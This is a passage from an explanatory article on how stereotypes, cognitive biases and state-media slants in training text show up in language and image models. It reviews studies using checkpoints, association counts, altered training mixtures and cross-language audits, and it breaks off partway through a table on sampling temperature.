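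A second finding fits merging better. Web pages rarely state the author's identity, so a model has trouble separating what a group's members write from what others write about them. When models were asked what life is like for non-binary people and people with impaired vision, their answers were closer in most comparisons to outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, its answer began with a remark about not being able to fully see pictures of crowds at the border. Prompting with a typical name, such as "Darnell Pierre", instead of the label "a Black man" often brought the answers closer to those of Black participants. This may have helped because names do appear next to what people write.

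### Whether compression removes errors

Compression might also help a model with limited capacity keep the truth and drop mistakes, because true statements tend to agree with one another while mistakes vary. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, including arithmetic, equations and derivatives. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version of the text and followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem in another.

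The obvious test is to check whether the model finds the correct solution likelier than the wrong one, but this flatters the model. Suppose it has no preference and gives 50% to the correct solution and 50% to errors, but can't tell which of ten errors to expect. Each error gets 5%, and the correct solution beats every one of them. Krestnikov instead added up the probability of every error that the program generating the problems could have made, an average of 12 per problem. On this measure, a model that simply reproduces the frequencies in its text gives the correct solution exactly 50%. The table shows the actual shares, in per cent:

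| Parameters | Correct share against random errors | Correct share against a consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 48.8 |

The largest model favored the truth over random errors by only nine points. On a second set of problems, its share was 59.4%. Small models assign a lot of probability to wrong answers that never appeared in their training text, so their low figures don't mean they favored errors.

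No model favored correct solutions over those that followed the consistent false rules. The shares are slightly under 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the largest model's share was 49.3%. Models also did not favor the original text in a test on Wikipedia paragraphs that consistently replaced terms, such as every "France" with "Japan".

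The one exception was a rule that made the same kind of mistake in the first multiplication but left the other steps correct. The truth's score against this rule rose to 55.6% in the largest model. Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

The first version of the paper claimed that compression was the mechanism, with random errors losing because they take more space to describe. Krestnikov has withdrawn that claim. The evidence for it was that going from one false rule to two raised the models' score on the pairwise test from 47% to 79%. On the new measure, the correct share was 47.9% with one false rule and 47.8% with two, so the whole jump came from splitting the probability between more errors. Krestnikov also lengthened a false rule by having it use 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored numbers. If models penalised errors for taking up space, the correct share should have risen with the rule's length,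 but in the largest model it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively.

The outcome seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution got about 55–57% when the false answer was random, but only 43–45% when one digit of the problem determined the false answer. The second result may partly reflect lower confidence in the correct answer, since that answer was still more likely than the particular false one in the text.

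Stereotypes are more like the consistent errors than the random ones. Writers who assume that engineers are men do so in similar contexts, so the assumption is easy to predict. A model might therefore discard some misprints and wrong dates but keep the stereotype in full. Stereotypes that appear more often could be even more likely to persist. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when consistent errors made up 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs when they made up 80%.

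The analogy is imperfect. Each of Krestnikov's problems has one right answer, whereas a story about an engineer can correctly use either pronoun, and many stereotypes exaggerate a real difference instead of inventing one. Ordinary text also contains much more indirect evidence against a false belief than a set of short maths problems does, and larger models are better at using such evidence, as with the colour of bananas. Still, the experiments give reason to doubt that training will remove a bias just because it is false.

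## How closely learned associations follow the training text

To find out whether a model's stereotypes match those in its training text, researchers have to measure both, but few developers publish the text. The developers of OLMo and Pythia, two families of open models, published both the text and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints from these and related models.

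They gave each checkpoint pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, adjusted for length. One set, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,677 pairs about race, gender, religion and other subjects. The other, StereoSet, supplied 2,106. OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, scored as follows on CrowS-Pairs:

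| Training steps | Share of pretraining | Stereotyped sentence preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 46.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 54.9% |
| 40,000 | 2.1% | 58.4% |
| 130,000 | 6.8% | 58.1% |
| 1,907,359 | 100% | 59.7% |

Nearly all of the rise in the model's stereotype score came in the first 7% of pretraining, though that was still about 270 billion tokens. The model kept improving at other things. Between step 130,000 and the end of pretraining, the typical probability it gave to the correct last word of a story passage rose from 15% to 21%, while its stereotype score rose by less than two points.

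### Counting associations in the text

To measure how strongly the text links two words, Yahia and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often the words appear near each other with how often they would if their positions were unrelated:

$$\mathrm{PMI}=\log_2\frac{k\,M}{a\,b}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the number of times each word occurs, *k* is the number of times the first occurs with the second within 40 words on either side, and *M* is the total number of words in the text. (The team also added 1 to each count, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.) Suppose that a text of 100 million words contains "Italy" 10,000 times. The other counts are invented too:

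| | "lazy" | "diligent" |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences in the text | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Occurrences near "Italy" | 64 | 8 |
| Ratio inside the logarithm | 160 | 80 |
| PMI in bits | 7.3 | 6.3 |

"Lazy" appears near "Italy" eight times as often as "diligent" does. But "lazy" is four times as common overall, so its association with Italy is only twice as strong, a difference of one bit. A window of 80 words catches many neighbours by chance, which inflates both words' association scores, but this cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

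The team calculated this difference for each pair of sentences, using samples of OLMo's and Pythia's training text. They then tested whether the models favoured the stereotype more strongly in pairs whose associations were more stereotyped in the text, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. Untrained models showed no correlation. From training step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was positive and statistically significant in both models and on both sets of pairs, and in OLMo it lasted through the later stages of training. It also held separately for most types of bias.

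Yahia and colleagues also report that, across checkpoints, the stereotype score rose with skill at predicting the last word of a passage (correlations between 0.80 and 0.96). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that rise early in training and then level off will be highly correlated.

One reason stereotypes appear so early may be that models learn simple patterns first, as Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They compared the predictions of 1,418 checkpoints with counts from the text each model had trained on. At first, the predictions mostly followed how common each word is. Then they followed how often a word comes after the one before it, and later how often it comes after the previous two, three or four words. As the models picked up longer sequences, their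 predictions moved away from the shorter ones, and larger models moved further. The order was the same in three network designs, on two text collections, and in models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

Word frequency, these sequence counts and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models gave to words in new sentences. Most of that variation is between common words such as "the" and rarer words such as "plumber". A stereotype affects only a few words in a few sentences, so the 98% figure doesn't show how much of a model's stereotyping these three factors explain.

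### Different seeds and different text

A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order in which it sees the training documents. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differed only in their seed. Overall scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 56.6% to 59.5% on StereoSet. But on the 72 CrowS-Pairs pairs about physical appearance, scores ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%. A difference of 14 pairs accounts for that whole spread of over 19 points. Scores generally varied less for subjects with more pairs (the range was 4.4 points for the 320 pairs about gender), which suggests that much of the variation is noise. A developer who picked a seed for its low score on appearance would probably gain very little.

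The team then compared 25 models that had the same design and had each trained on 100 billion tokens, but from different mixtures of text. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7, a mixture of sources | 56.2 | 61.0 |
| Dolma 1.7 without Reddit | 56.3 | 60.4 |
| Falcon+CC, web pages | 56.1 | 61.7 |
| Top 10% of Falcon+CC by a quality filter | 59.8 | 63.7 |
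| DCLM-Baseline, filtered web pages | 59.2 | 61.9 |
| Top 10% of DCLM-Baseline by the same filter | 57.3 | 62.9 |
| Top 3% of DCLM-Baseline by educational value | 52.0 | 60.0 |

A consistent rule linking changes in the training text to changes in bias scores is hard to find. The same quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score on one collection and lowered it on another. Removing Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions. Mixing collections didn't average their effects either. A model trained on three parts DCLM-Baseline to one part Dolma scored 63.5% on StereoSet, higher than models trained on either collection alone.

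Some of these differences may be chance. Each mixture was tested with only one seed, and in the smaller Pythia models, changing the seed alone moved the overall score by up to four points. The seven-point drop from keeping only the most educational 3% of pages is less likely to be chance. But FineWeb-Edu, another collection chosen for educational value, scored 57.2%, about the average for all 25 models. None of the mixtures removed the preference for stereotypes, perhaps because all are large collections of mostly English text with much the same stereotypes.

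### What sentence pairs measure

The untrained OLMo model scored 57% on gender and 21% on religion, so a score of 50% does not reliably indicate neutrality. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so its scores probably depend on how each sentence divides into tokens. By the end of training, the religion score had doubled to 43%. Someone who saw only that final score would conclude that the model leans against religious stereotypes, even though training had moved it a long way towards them.

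Yahia and colleagues found another problem when they added random noise to a model's representation of the word that names the group or occupation, such as "Italy". The noise weakened the preference for stereotyped sentences. In the four base models they tested, it removed 54–85% of the preference in pairs about race but only 29–46% in pairs about gender. Some of the preference may have remained because the noise left some information about the group intact. But part of it may also have had nothing to do with the group, because one of the two words was more likely in that kind of sentence.

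The team added the noise to find where a model stores the association. They then restored the original internal state at one position and one layer, a technique called activation patching, and measured how much of the lost preference returned. Restoring the state for the group word at the first layer brought back 45–82% of it. They repeated the test using the state from the other version of the model, swapping between the base model and the assistant built from it. This changed the share recovered at the first layer by at most 2.4 percentage points, and the results at later layers were also similar. The association therefore seems to have the same internal form before and after post-training, at least in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Post-training had barely changed these models' parameters, so a large difference would have been surprising.

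Sentence pairs also test only the probability a model assigns to text, not the text it writes. Asking the model questions instead does not work early in training. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of bias, the smaller OLMo models kept choosing the same letter whatever the question. Because the test spreads stereotyped answers evenly over the letters, a model that always answers "A" appears to have no bias.

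### Counting people in training pictures

For image models, researchers can count the people in the training pictures directly. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) audited a public collection of 400 million captioned web pictures, using automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender and race or ethnicity of almost 200 million people. About 42% looked like men and 35% like women, and the rest were unclear or mixed. Race was harder to label, and the classifier marked more than half of the people as unclear. Two human annotators who checked a sample agreed with each other on race only slightly more often than they agreed with the classifier.

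The team also searched the captions for 63 words related to crime. In pictures with such captions, men were 57% more common than in the collection as a whole, people labelled Black were 51% more common, and people labelled Middle Eastern were 206% more common. White and East Asian people were 22% less common. A caption describes the whole picture, so these counts don't show whether a person is a suspect, a police officer or a victim, and a model trained on the captions has the same difficulty telling them apart.

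Girrbach and colleagues compared the pictures with the models using more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated the share of women in the pictures whose captions contained it, leaving out pictures that showed both sexes. They then measured how strongly CLIP, the kind of caption-matching model that includes OpenCLIP, associated each word with pictures of women. They also had Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, draw each kind of person 100 times.

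The share of women in the training pictures explained 57–71% of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on the test pictures, and 63–64% in Stable Diffusion's images. That is a lot for a single count that ignores everything else in the captions. The team couldn't reach a conclusion about race, because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white.

A good fit doesn't mean the model copied the proportions. Suppose the training pictures for three jobs show 30%, 50% and 70% women, and a generator draws 10%, 50% and 90%. A straight line fits these points perfectly, so the training proportions account for all of the variation in the output, even though the generator has exaggerated both skews.

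Fitting curves instead of straight lines explained only one to three percentage points of the remaining 30–40%. Some of the rest must come from errors in the labels. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that associations can also spread through other words. To take an invented example, if "welder" rarely appears in captions with people but often appears with "helmet", and "helmet" appears mostly with men, a model might learn to draw welders as men without having seen many male welders.

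Word counts also link "Italians" with "lazy" equally in "Italians are not lazy" and "Italians are lazy." A large model can distinguish the two sentences, so its associations may differ from the counts because they reflect the negation.

### Age in the census, online and in models

Guilbeault and colleagues, whose résumé experiment showed that ChatGPT made women younger than men, examined data on the real world, online media and models. In American production and service jobs, for example, women were older than men on average in every census year the researchers examined, but in Google's images of the same kinds of jobs, the men were older.

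Their evidence about online text is less direct, because they measured associations inside nine language models trained on such text instead of counting words in the text itself. In one of these models, GPT-2 Large, social categories that were more strongly associated with men also tended to be more strongly associated with old age, with a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 categories. But a model can add skews of its own, so this can't show how much of the association was already in the text.

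The same skew appeared when ChatGPT chose the applicant's gender itself, with the men 1.3 years older than the women on average. When ChatGPT then scored the résumés, it rated older applicants higher, and age helped men more than it helped women. The study finds a consistent distortion in pictures, models and decisions, but it doesn't identify which documents any of the models learned it from.

### Cognitive biases and national values

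Training text may also pass on human errors of reasoning. In anchoring, for instance, an irrelevant number affects a person's estimate. A model shows the same bias if it allocates more money to a project after being asked whether it plans to allocate more than 74%. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested 32 such biases to find out whether they come from pretraining or from the instructions and replies used in later training.

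Researchers trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two sets of instructions, each model's own and the other's. In their biases, the resulting models resembled those with the same base more than those trained on the same instructions, which suggests that the biases came more from the base model. On a scale where 0 means that groups overlap and 1 means that they are clearly separate, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by instructions scored 0.03. Both scores are low, so the groups were far from distinct, but models built on Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

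Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. But they didn't measure the training text, and OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in the text they were trained on. Some of the biases hardly appeared in the base models. Both scored close to zero on one measure of how much a believable conclusion affects judgements of an argument. After training on their original instructions, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Most of the models kept the direction of bias associated with their base model when the instructions were swapped, so pretraining may have created a tendency that appeared only after later training.

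Values differ between countries, and models seem to have learned some of these differences. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested whether three models have similar internal representations of countries whose people gave similar answers to the World Values Survey, which asks about social, political and moral values. Across 903 pairs of countries, the correlation between similarity in representations and similarity in answers was 0.28 for Gemma, 0.34 for Llama and 0.52 for Qwen. Geographic distance alone gave a correlation of 0.25, and only Qwen's was much higher. These figures measure how the models represent countries, not whose values a model expresses when nobody mentions a country.

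Comparing a model's own answers with a national survey can also mislead. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) points out that people's opinions on different questions are related, which the usual question-by-question comparison ignores. A model could match a country's percentages on religion and on divorce while combining views on the two in ways that few people there do. The survey may also be an unreliable standard. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites a warning that the survey's measures of values aren't comparable across countries, except among rich democracies.

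### Why correlation with the text isn't enough

A base model's associations come from its training text, apart from the effects of its design and of chance. It is hard to find out which part of the text produced a given association, because many features of the text occur together. Documents that put "nurse" near "she" also tend to describe nurses as caring, mention their husbands and quote doctors called David. A count of any one of these features will therefore correlate with the model's behaviour, even if that feature had no effect on it.

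A model can even match text it never trained on. Stable Diffusion learned from parts of LAION-5B, a later and larger collection, yet the counts from LAION-400M predicted the images it generated about as well as they predicted CLIP's associations. The two collections presumably have similar skews, so a good fit with one doesn't establish that a model learned its associations from that collection.

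The experiment with 25 mixtures of text comes closer to testing cause, because the developers changed the text and trained new models. But removing Reddit text also took out slang, arguments and common topics along with the stereotypes, and any of these could have changed the scores. Isolating the effect of the stereotypes would require changing only the sentences that contain them.

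## What happens when the source text is changed

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, came close to that experiment. They studied group favouritism, the tendency to praise one's own group and disparage others. They had 56 language models write 2,000 sentences each, starting with "We are" or "They are", and used a classifier to label every sentence positive, neutral or negative. They labelled human sentences from four collections of web text in the same way. Then they further trained three families of models on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats.

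A figure of 2 in the first column of the table means that the odds of a positive sentence were twice as high after "We are" as after "They are". The second column gives the odds of a negative sentence after "They are" divided by the odds after "We are".

| | Praise for "us" | Hostility to "them" |
|---|---|---|
| Human web text | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| The 56 models | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| Three families before the tweets | 1.86 | 1.82 |
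| The same families after the tweets | 4.61 | 6.50 |

To find out which tweets mattered, the team retrained the smallest GPT-2 on versions of the collection with some sentences removed. Removing either the positive sentences about "us" or the negative ones about "them" reduced both biases. Removing both kinds returned the biases to about their level before the model was trained on the tweets, or lower, and almost eliminated its extra praise for "us". This is good evidence that those sentences caused the increase in bias, because the rest of the tweets stayed the same.

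Removing only half of these sentences made little difference. If the model had simply copied the "We are" sentences in the tweets, halving the positive ones would have halved their odds. It probably picked up the partisan tone from other sentences too. The test covers only sentences with these two openings, so it can't show whether favouritism in other wording fell by as much. Hu and colleagues also added the tweets to models that had already been trained, because they couldn't afford to train new ones.

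### Stereotypes mixed into Wikipedia

Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025), in *From n-gram to Attention*, did train models from scratch, which was affordable because the models were tiny. Each learned from about 1.5 million sentences of English Wikipedia. The team had GPT-4o write 1,000 stereotyped sentences, and mixed none, a third or all of them into the text. They tested the models on CrowS-Pairs, the sentence pairs that Yahia and colleagues used to compare mixtures of training text. These are the average percentages of pairs in which the models preferred the stereotype:

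| Stereotyped sentences, as a share of the text | Smallest models | Models with 12–14 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 51.3 |
| 0.02% | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| 0.07% | 52.4 | 49.1 |

A few hundred sentences seem to have shifted the smallest models' scores by five points. The larger models' scores didn't shift in the same direction, and Kabir and colleagues suggest that extra capacity makes a model more robust. But scores within each group typically varied by three to five points, so the evidence for either effect is weak. Even the larger models here are about a thousandth the size of a 13-billion-parameter model, and may have learned too little English for the test to mean much. The scores stayed low even when the team mixed the 1,000 stereotyped sentences with only 1,000 neutral ones, which made half the text stereotyped.

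The date of the text appeared to matter more. Models of the standard design scored 34% when trained on Wikipedia from 2018, 47% on the 2020 version and 45% on the 2024 version. Three separate samples of the 2020 version gave similar scores, so the differences probably weren't due to chance in picking sentences. They may reflect a change in the attitudes expressed in Wikipedia, but the samples seem to have differed in other ways too. The average sentence had 22 words in the 2018 sample, 29 in the 2020 sample and 15 in the 2024 sample.

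Kabir and colleagues also tested models that only count word sequences, and some of those that counted six words at a time scored about 26%. This score is probably an artefact, although it looks like a strong preference against stereotypes. If none of the six-word sequences in a pair of sentences appeared in a model's training data, the model gives both sentences the same probability, and the scoring rule counts a tie as a preference against the stereotype.

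### State media in Chinese training text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to trace a slant from its source to commercial models. It examines government control of the press in six studies, five of them about China. China's government sends newspapers scripts to print, and the team used 530,694 articles identified as following these scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, and call the combined set state-coordinated media.

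The first study searched for this material in CulturaX, a public training collection derived from Common Crawl. The team counted two documents as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences. Two assistants then read pairs that barely passed this threshold. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other put the figure at 95%.

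About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The share was between 3% and 24% for documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, depending on the term, and close to the overall rate for documents about football or the weather. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copied text. Waight and colleagues point out that matches outnumbered pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but that ratio compares copied passages with whole pages on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for text copied from Wikipedia in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1.

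Developers of commercial models might have removed this material, so in the second study the team looked for traces of it in the models. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages, then gave five GPT and Claude models the first half of each phrase. The models completed 3–10% of the state phrases almost exactly, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. Their training data therefore probably included the state phrases, but the test can't show how much state media it included or whether that affected the opinions in their answers.

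The third study tested the effect directly. The team took Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or ordinary web pages from CulturaX. They then trained every version on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions, and asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to China's government than the answer from a version without the extra Chinese text.

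After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the earliest point tested, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that "China is a democratic country", while the version trained on ordinary web pages still answered yes. The difference between scripted and other state-controlled news is the most informative result, because the two sets covered similar events in the same language.

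Continuing a finished model's training is not the same as training one from scratch, and several differences probably made the effect larger:

- **Order.** Text seen late in training tends to influence a model more, and the scripted articles came last, apart from the English instructions.
- **Concentration.** The model read nothing but scripted news during this stage. A random sample of 64,000 Chinese documents from CulturaX would contain about 1,050 that match state-coordinated media.
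- **Earlier knowledge.** Llama 2 knew little Chinese, so the new articles had few other Chinese sources to compete with.

The team also used LoRA, which needs less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters, and this could have changed the result in either direction. They repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1, but they still describe it as showing a plausible mechanism and don't know how closely it resembles commercial training. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team's account for general readers, includes the same warning about recently added documents. On the other hand, the team's two sets of articles capture only part of what the Chinese state does to the press, leaving out most of the indirect effects, such as criticism that nobody published.

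A stronger test would be to alter documents in the original training text and repeat the relevant part of pretraining. *Rewriting History* (2025) sets out a procedure for this, in which researchers choose how many documents to change and how much training to repeat.

### How a prompt selects what the model imitates

The Llama model changed most when asked questions in Chinese. It also changed when asked in other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese and therefore many tokens. Because a base model learns separate frequencies for each kind of document, its answers to a Chinese prompt depend mostly on Chinese documents. Roughly speaking, given the prompt *x*, the model averages over the kinds of document *k* that the prompt might come from:

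$$P(\text{praise}\mid x)=\sum_k P(k\mid x)\,P(\text{praise}\mid k,x)$$

Suppose that official documents praise a party congress 95% of the time and other documents 40% of the time. The prompt doesn't change either habit, but it does change how likely the text is to be official (the figures are invented):

| Prompt about the congress | Probability that the text is official | Probability of praise |
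|---|---|---|
| In English | 2% | 41% |
| In everyday Chinese | 20% | 51% |
| In the phrases of official Chinese | 80% | 84% |

The style of a question therefore affects the answer in the same way its language does. A question that uses a propagandist's vocabulary is more likely to get a propagandist's answer, even if the person asking is only curious. The separation between languages isn't complete, because a model uses the same parameters for all of them, so what it learns in one can affect its answers in another.

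In their fourth study, Waight and colleagues looked for this pattern in commercial assistants. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that readers couldn't tell which language each came from. Nine research assistants picked the answer originally in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% for other questions. When language models judged a larger set of questions, they rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China in 73% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o, 69% for Claude Sonnet and 88% for Claude Opus. In several models, Chinese answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea.

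The questions in that study came from the researchers. For the fifth study, they collected 952 questions that real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, from logs of ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same difference. Half of the political requests in the team's sample of the ChatGPT logs asked it to write something, such as a school essay or a document for work, so its slant could end up in text that other people read.

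These models have since been retired, and the team has repeated the tests on newer ones. *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The new test leaves out questions that a model refused in either language, and Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro each lost more than a fifth of their questions this way. *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state phrases. But the team also changed the instructions and searched the whole reply for a match, so these changes may explain part of the increase.

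A model can be biased even if its answers differ little between languages. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones in only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already full of praise. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares different models in the same language, and it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. Political steering by the developer could produce that result without any influence from the training text.

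Comparing languages also can't show that state media causes the gap. People writing in Chinese might think better of China than people writing in English even if the press were free, and developers might train their assistants differently in the two languages. The experiment with Llama makes it more plausible that scripted news has an effect, but it doesn't show how much of the gap in commercial models is due to scripted news.

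Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that pretraining has little to do with national bias. They gave seven base models and the assistants built from them short stories about a dispute between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral, including Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose training text Bladon and Bent describe as mainly Chinese. The Qwen base model's odds of siding with China were 0.86 to 1, not distinguishable from even, while the odds for the assistant built from it were about 18 to 1.

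This is a serious objection to the idea that a slanted text always produces a slanted model. It is weaker against Waight and colleagues, because imaginary disputes over airspace are unlike the subjects that Chinese state media script most heavily, namely leaders and party institutions. Bladon and Bent also can't rule out biases in base models that a forced choice between "A" and "B" doesn't reveal. When they presented the disputes in Chinese, all seven base models moved towards China. The shift was small, raising the odds by about 38% on average, but it can't have come from post-training. Among the assistants, five moved towards China and two moved away.

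The political opinions of at least one base model closely resemble those in its training text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.91 between the political stances in a collection used to pretrain OLMo 3 and those of the base model. As the paper acknowledges, this correlation doesn't establish cause.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

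In their sixth study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the Chinese pattern holds elsewhere. English and Spanish were unsuitable because people in many countries publish in them, so the team chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam and Iceland. They put about 134 questions per country to four models, in both the national language and English, and compared the results with a press freedom index from Reporters Without Borders.

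The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its national language was more favourable to its government and institutions than the answer in English. In the freest countries, the answers were similar in both languages or slightly more critical in the national language. The pattern was much the same when the team compared with Spanish instead of English. It didn't appear when they asked about the United States or China in these languages, so answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom aren't simply more positive about everything. According to *Cross-National Audit*, the pattern also holds for newer models.

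Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including wealth, how much people publish online, and perhaps how they talk about their leaders in private. Waight and colleagues accept that each of the six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that influence through the training data fits all six best. It seems reasonable to conclude that the effect exists, though the studies don't give a good estimate of its size. The team has no evidence that governments were trying to influence language models, but expects some to start.

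### Models trained on narrow or old text

Other researchers have replaced the whole training text instead of adding to it. For *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, the Brontës and George Eliot. The model's dialogue sounded right for the period but soon stopped making sense.

Mahran and Simbeck were more interested in the model's internal states, which they examined with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rebuild a model's internal state from a few active units out of several thousand, in the hope that each unit will correspond to something a person can name. The researchers fed the model 665 short phrases, such as "His wife", labelled with 11 themes from the novels, and recorded which units responded. Across the eight layers they found 523 selective units, with gender and family the most prominent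 themes, but most units were poor detectors of their theme. Because the researchers chose the themes in advance and trained no model on other books for comparison, the results can't show that training on these novels made gender more prominent.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. The team also trained a "modern twin" on recent web pages, using the same design and amount of computing. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on knowledge. Leaving out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the difference. The team suspects that much of the remaining difference comes from errors in scanned books and from the subjects people wrote about then.

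Talkie was also worse at predicting later events. Levine and colleagues measured its loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off. Yet the model can do more than repeat its training text. Given a few example computer programs, it could write some very simple new ones, and it reversed a cipher program by changing a plus sign to a minus.

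A historian's essay, *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, describes asking talkie 70 times for its profession, age and home. The answers overwhelmingly described men, often living in London, with professions that included "Physician", "Journalist" and "Gentleman". They resemble the people who published in English at the time, rather than everyone who spoke it. This is a clear case of a model reproducing a bias in whose writing survives, because nobody would have chosen an identity such as "Compositor" as an assistant's default.

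This text still includes some modern introductions and misdated documents that the filters missed, so talkie contains some information about the Second World War and the United Nations. Its conversational version was trained partly on etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, but Claude graded its replies during training, and an earlier version wrote in modern-style lists after being trained this way. The style of its replies is therefore weaker evidence about 1930 than the base model's predictions.

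Other projects use even older text. TimeCapsuleLLM, a student's hobby project described in Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, uses only texts published in London between 1800 and 1875. Its output isn't always coherent. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on text from before 1913. To keep modern language out of its later training, they limited the vocabulary of the replies it learned from to words found in the historical sources.

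A model can produce old-fashioned writing without being trained only on old text. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. In a comparison of the probabilities that models gave to possible answers, some modern models did worse than chance on the longer answers because they gave a modern style a higher probability than the authentic one. Talkie's base model did best. But in tests of written answers, the recent general model Kimi K3 had an average dating error of 6.6 years, compared with 12.6 for talkie's conversational version. A model trained on almost everything can apparently draw on the right part of its training text when prompted to, though talkie's answers scored higher for human authenticity.

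There is less evidence about attitudes. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the values of its sources and may offend people, but their comparison with the modern twin covers knowledge and skills. Even if the twins wrote differently about women or foreigners, the date of the text might not be the reason, since books and newspapers also differ from web pages in who writes them and why. The Ranke-4B models from the University of Zurich could allow a closer comparison. According to daily.dev, each has 4 billion parameters, and their cut-off dates are 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. If the 1929 and 1939 versions wrote differently about Germany, the most likely cause would be what people published in those ten years.

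## How sampling exaggerates common patterns

A trained model produces probabilities, and a separate procedure uses them to choose words. In the earlier example, "he" follows "The engineer said that" 80% of the time and "she" 20%. The simplest procedure, greedy choice, always picks the most likely token. With greedy choice, even a model that had learned these frequencies exactly would write "he" every time.

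### Temperature and truncation

Most programs pick tokens at random instead, after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called temperature. They raise each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

$$q(x)=\frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_y p(y)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities. Probabilities of 80% and 20% become 0.64 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum gives 94% and 6%.

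| Setting | "he" | "she" |
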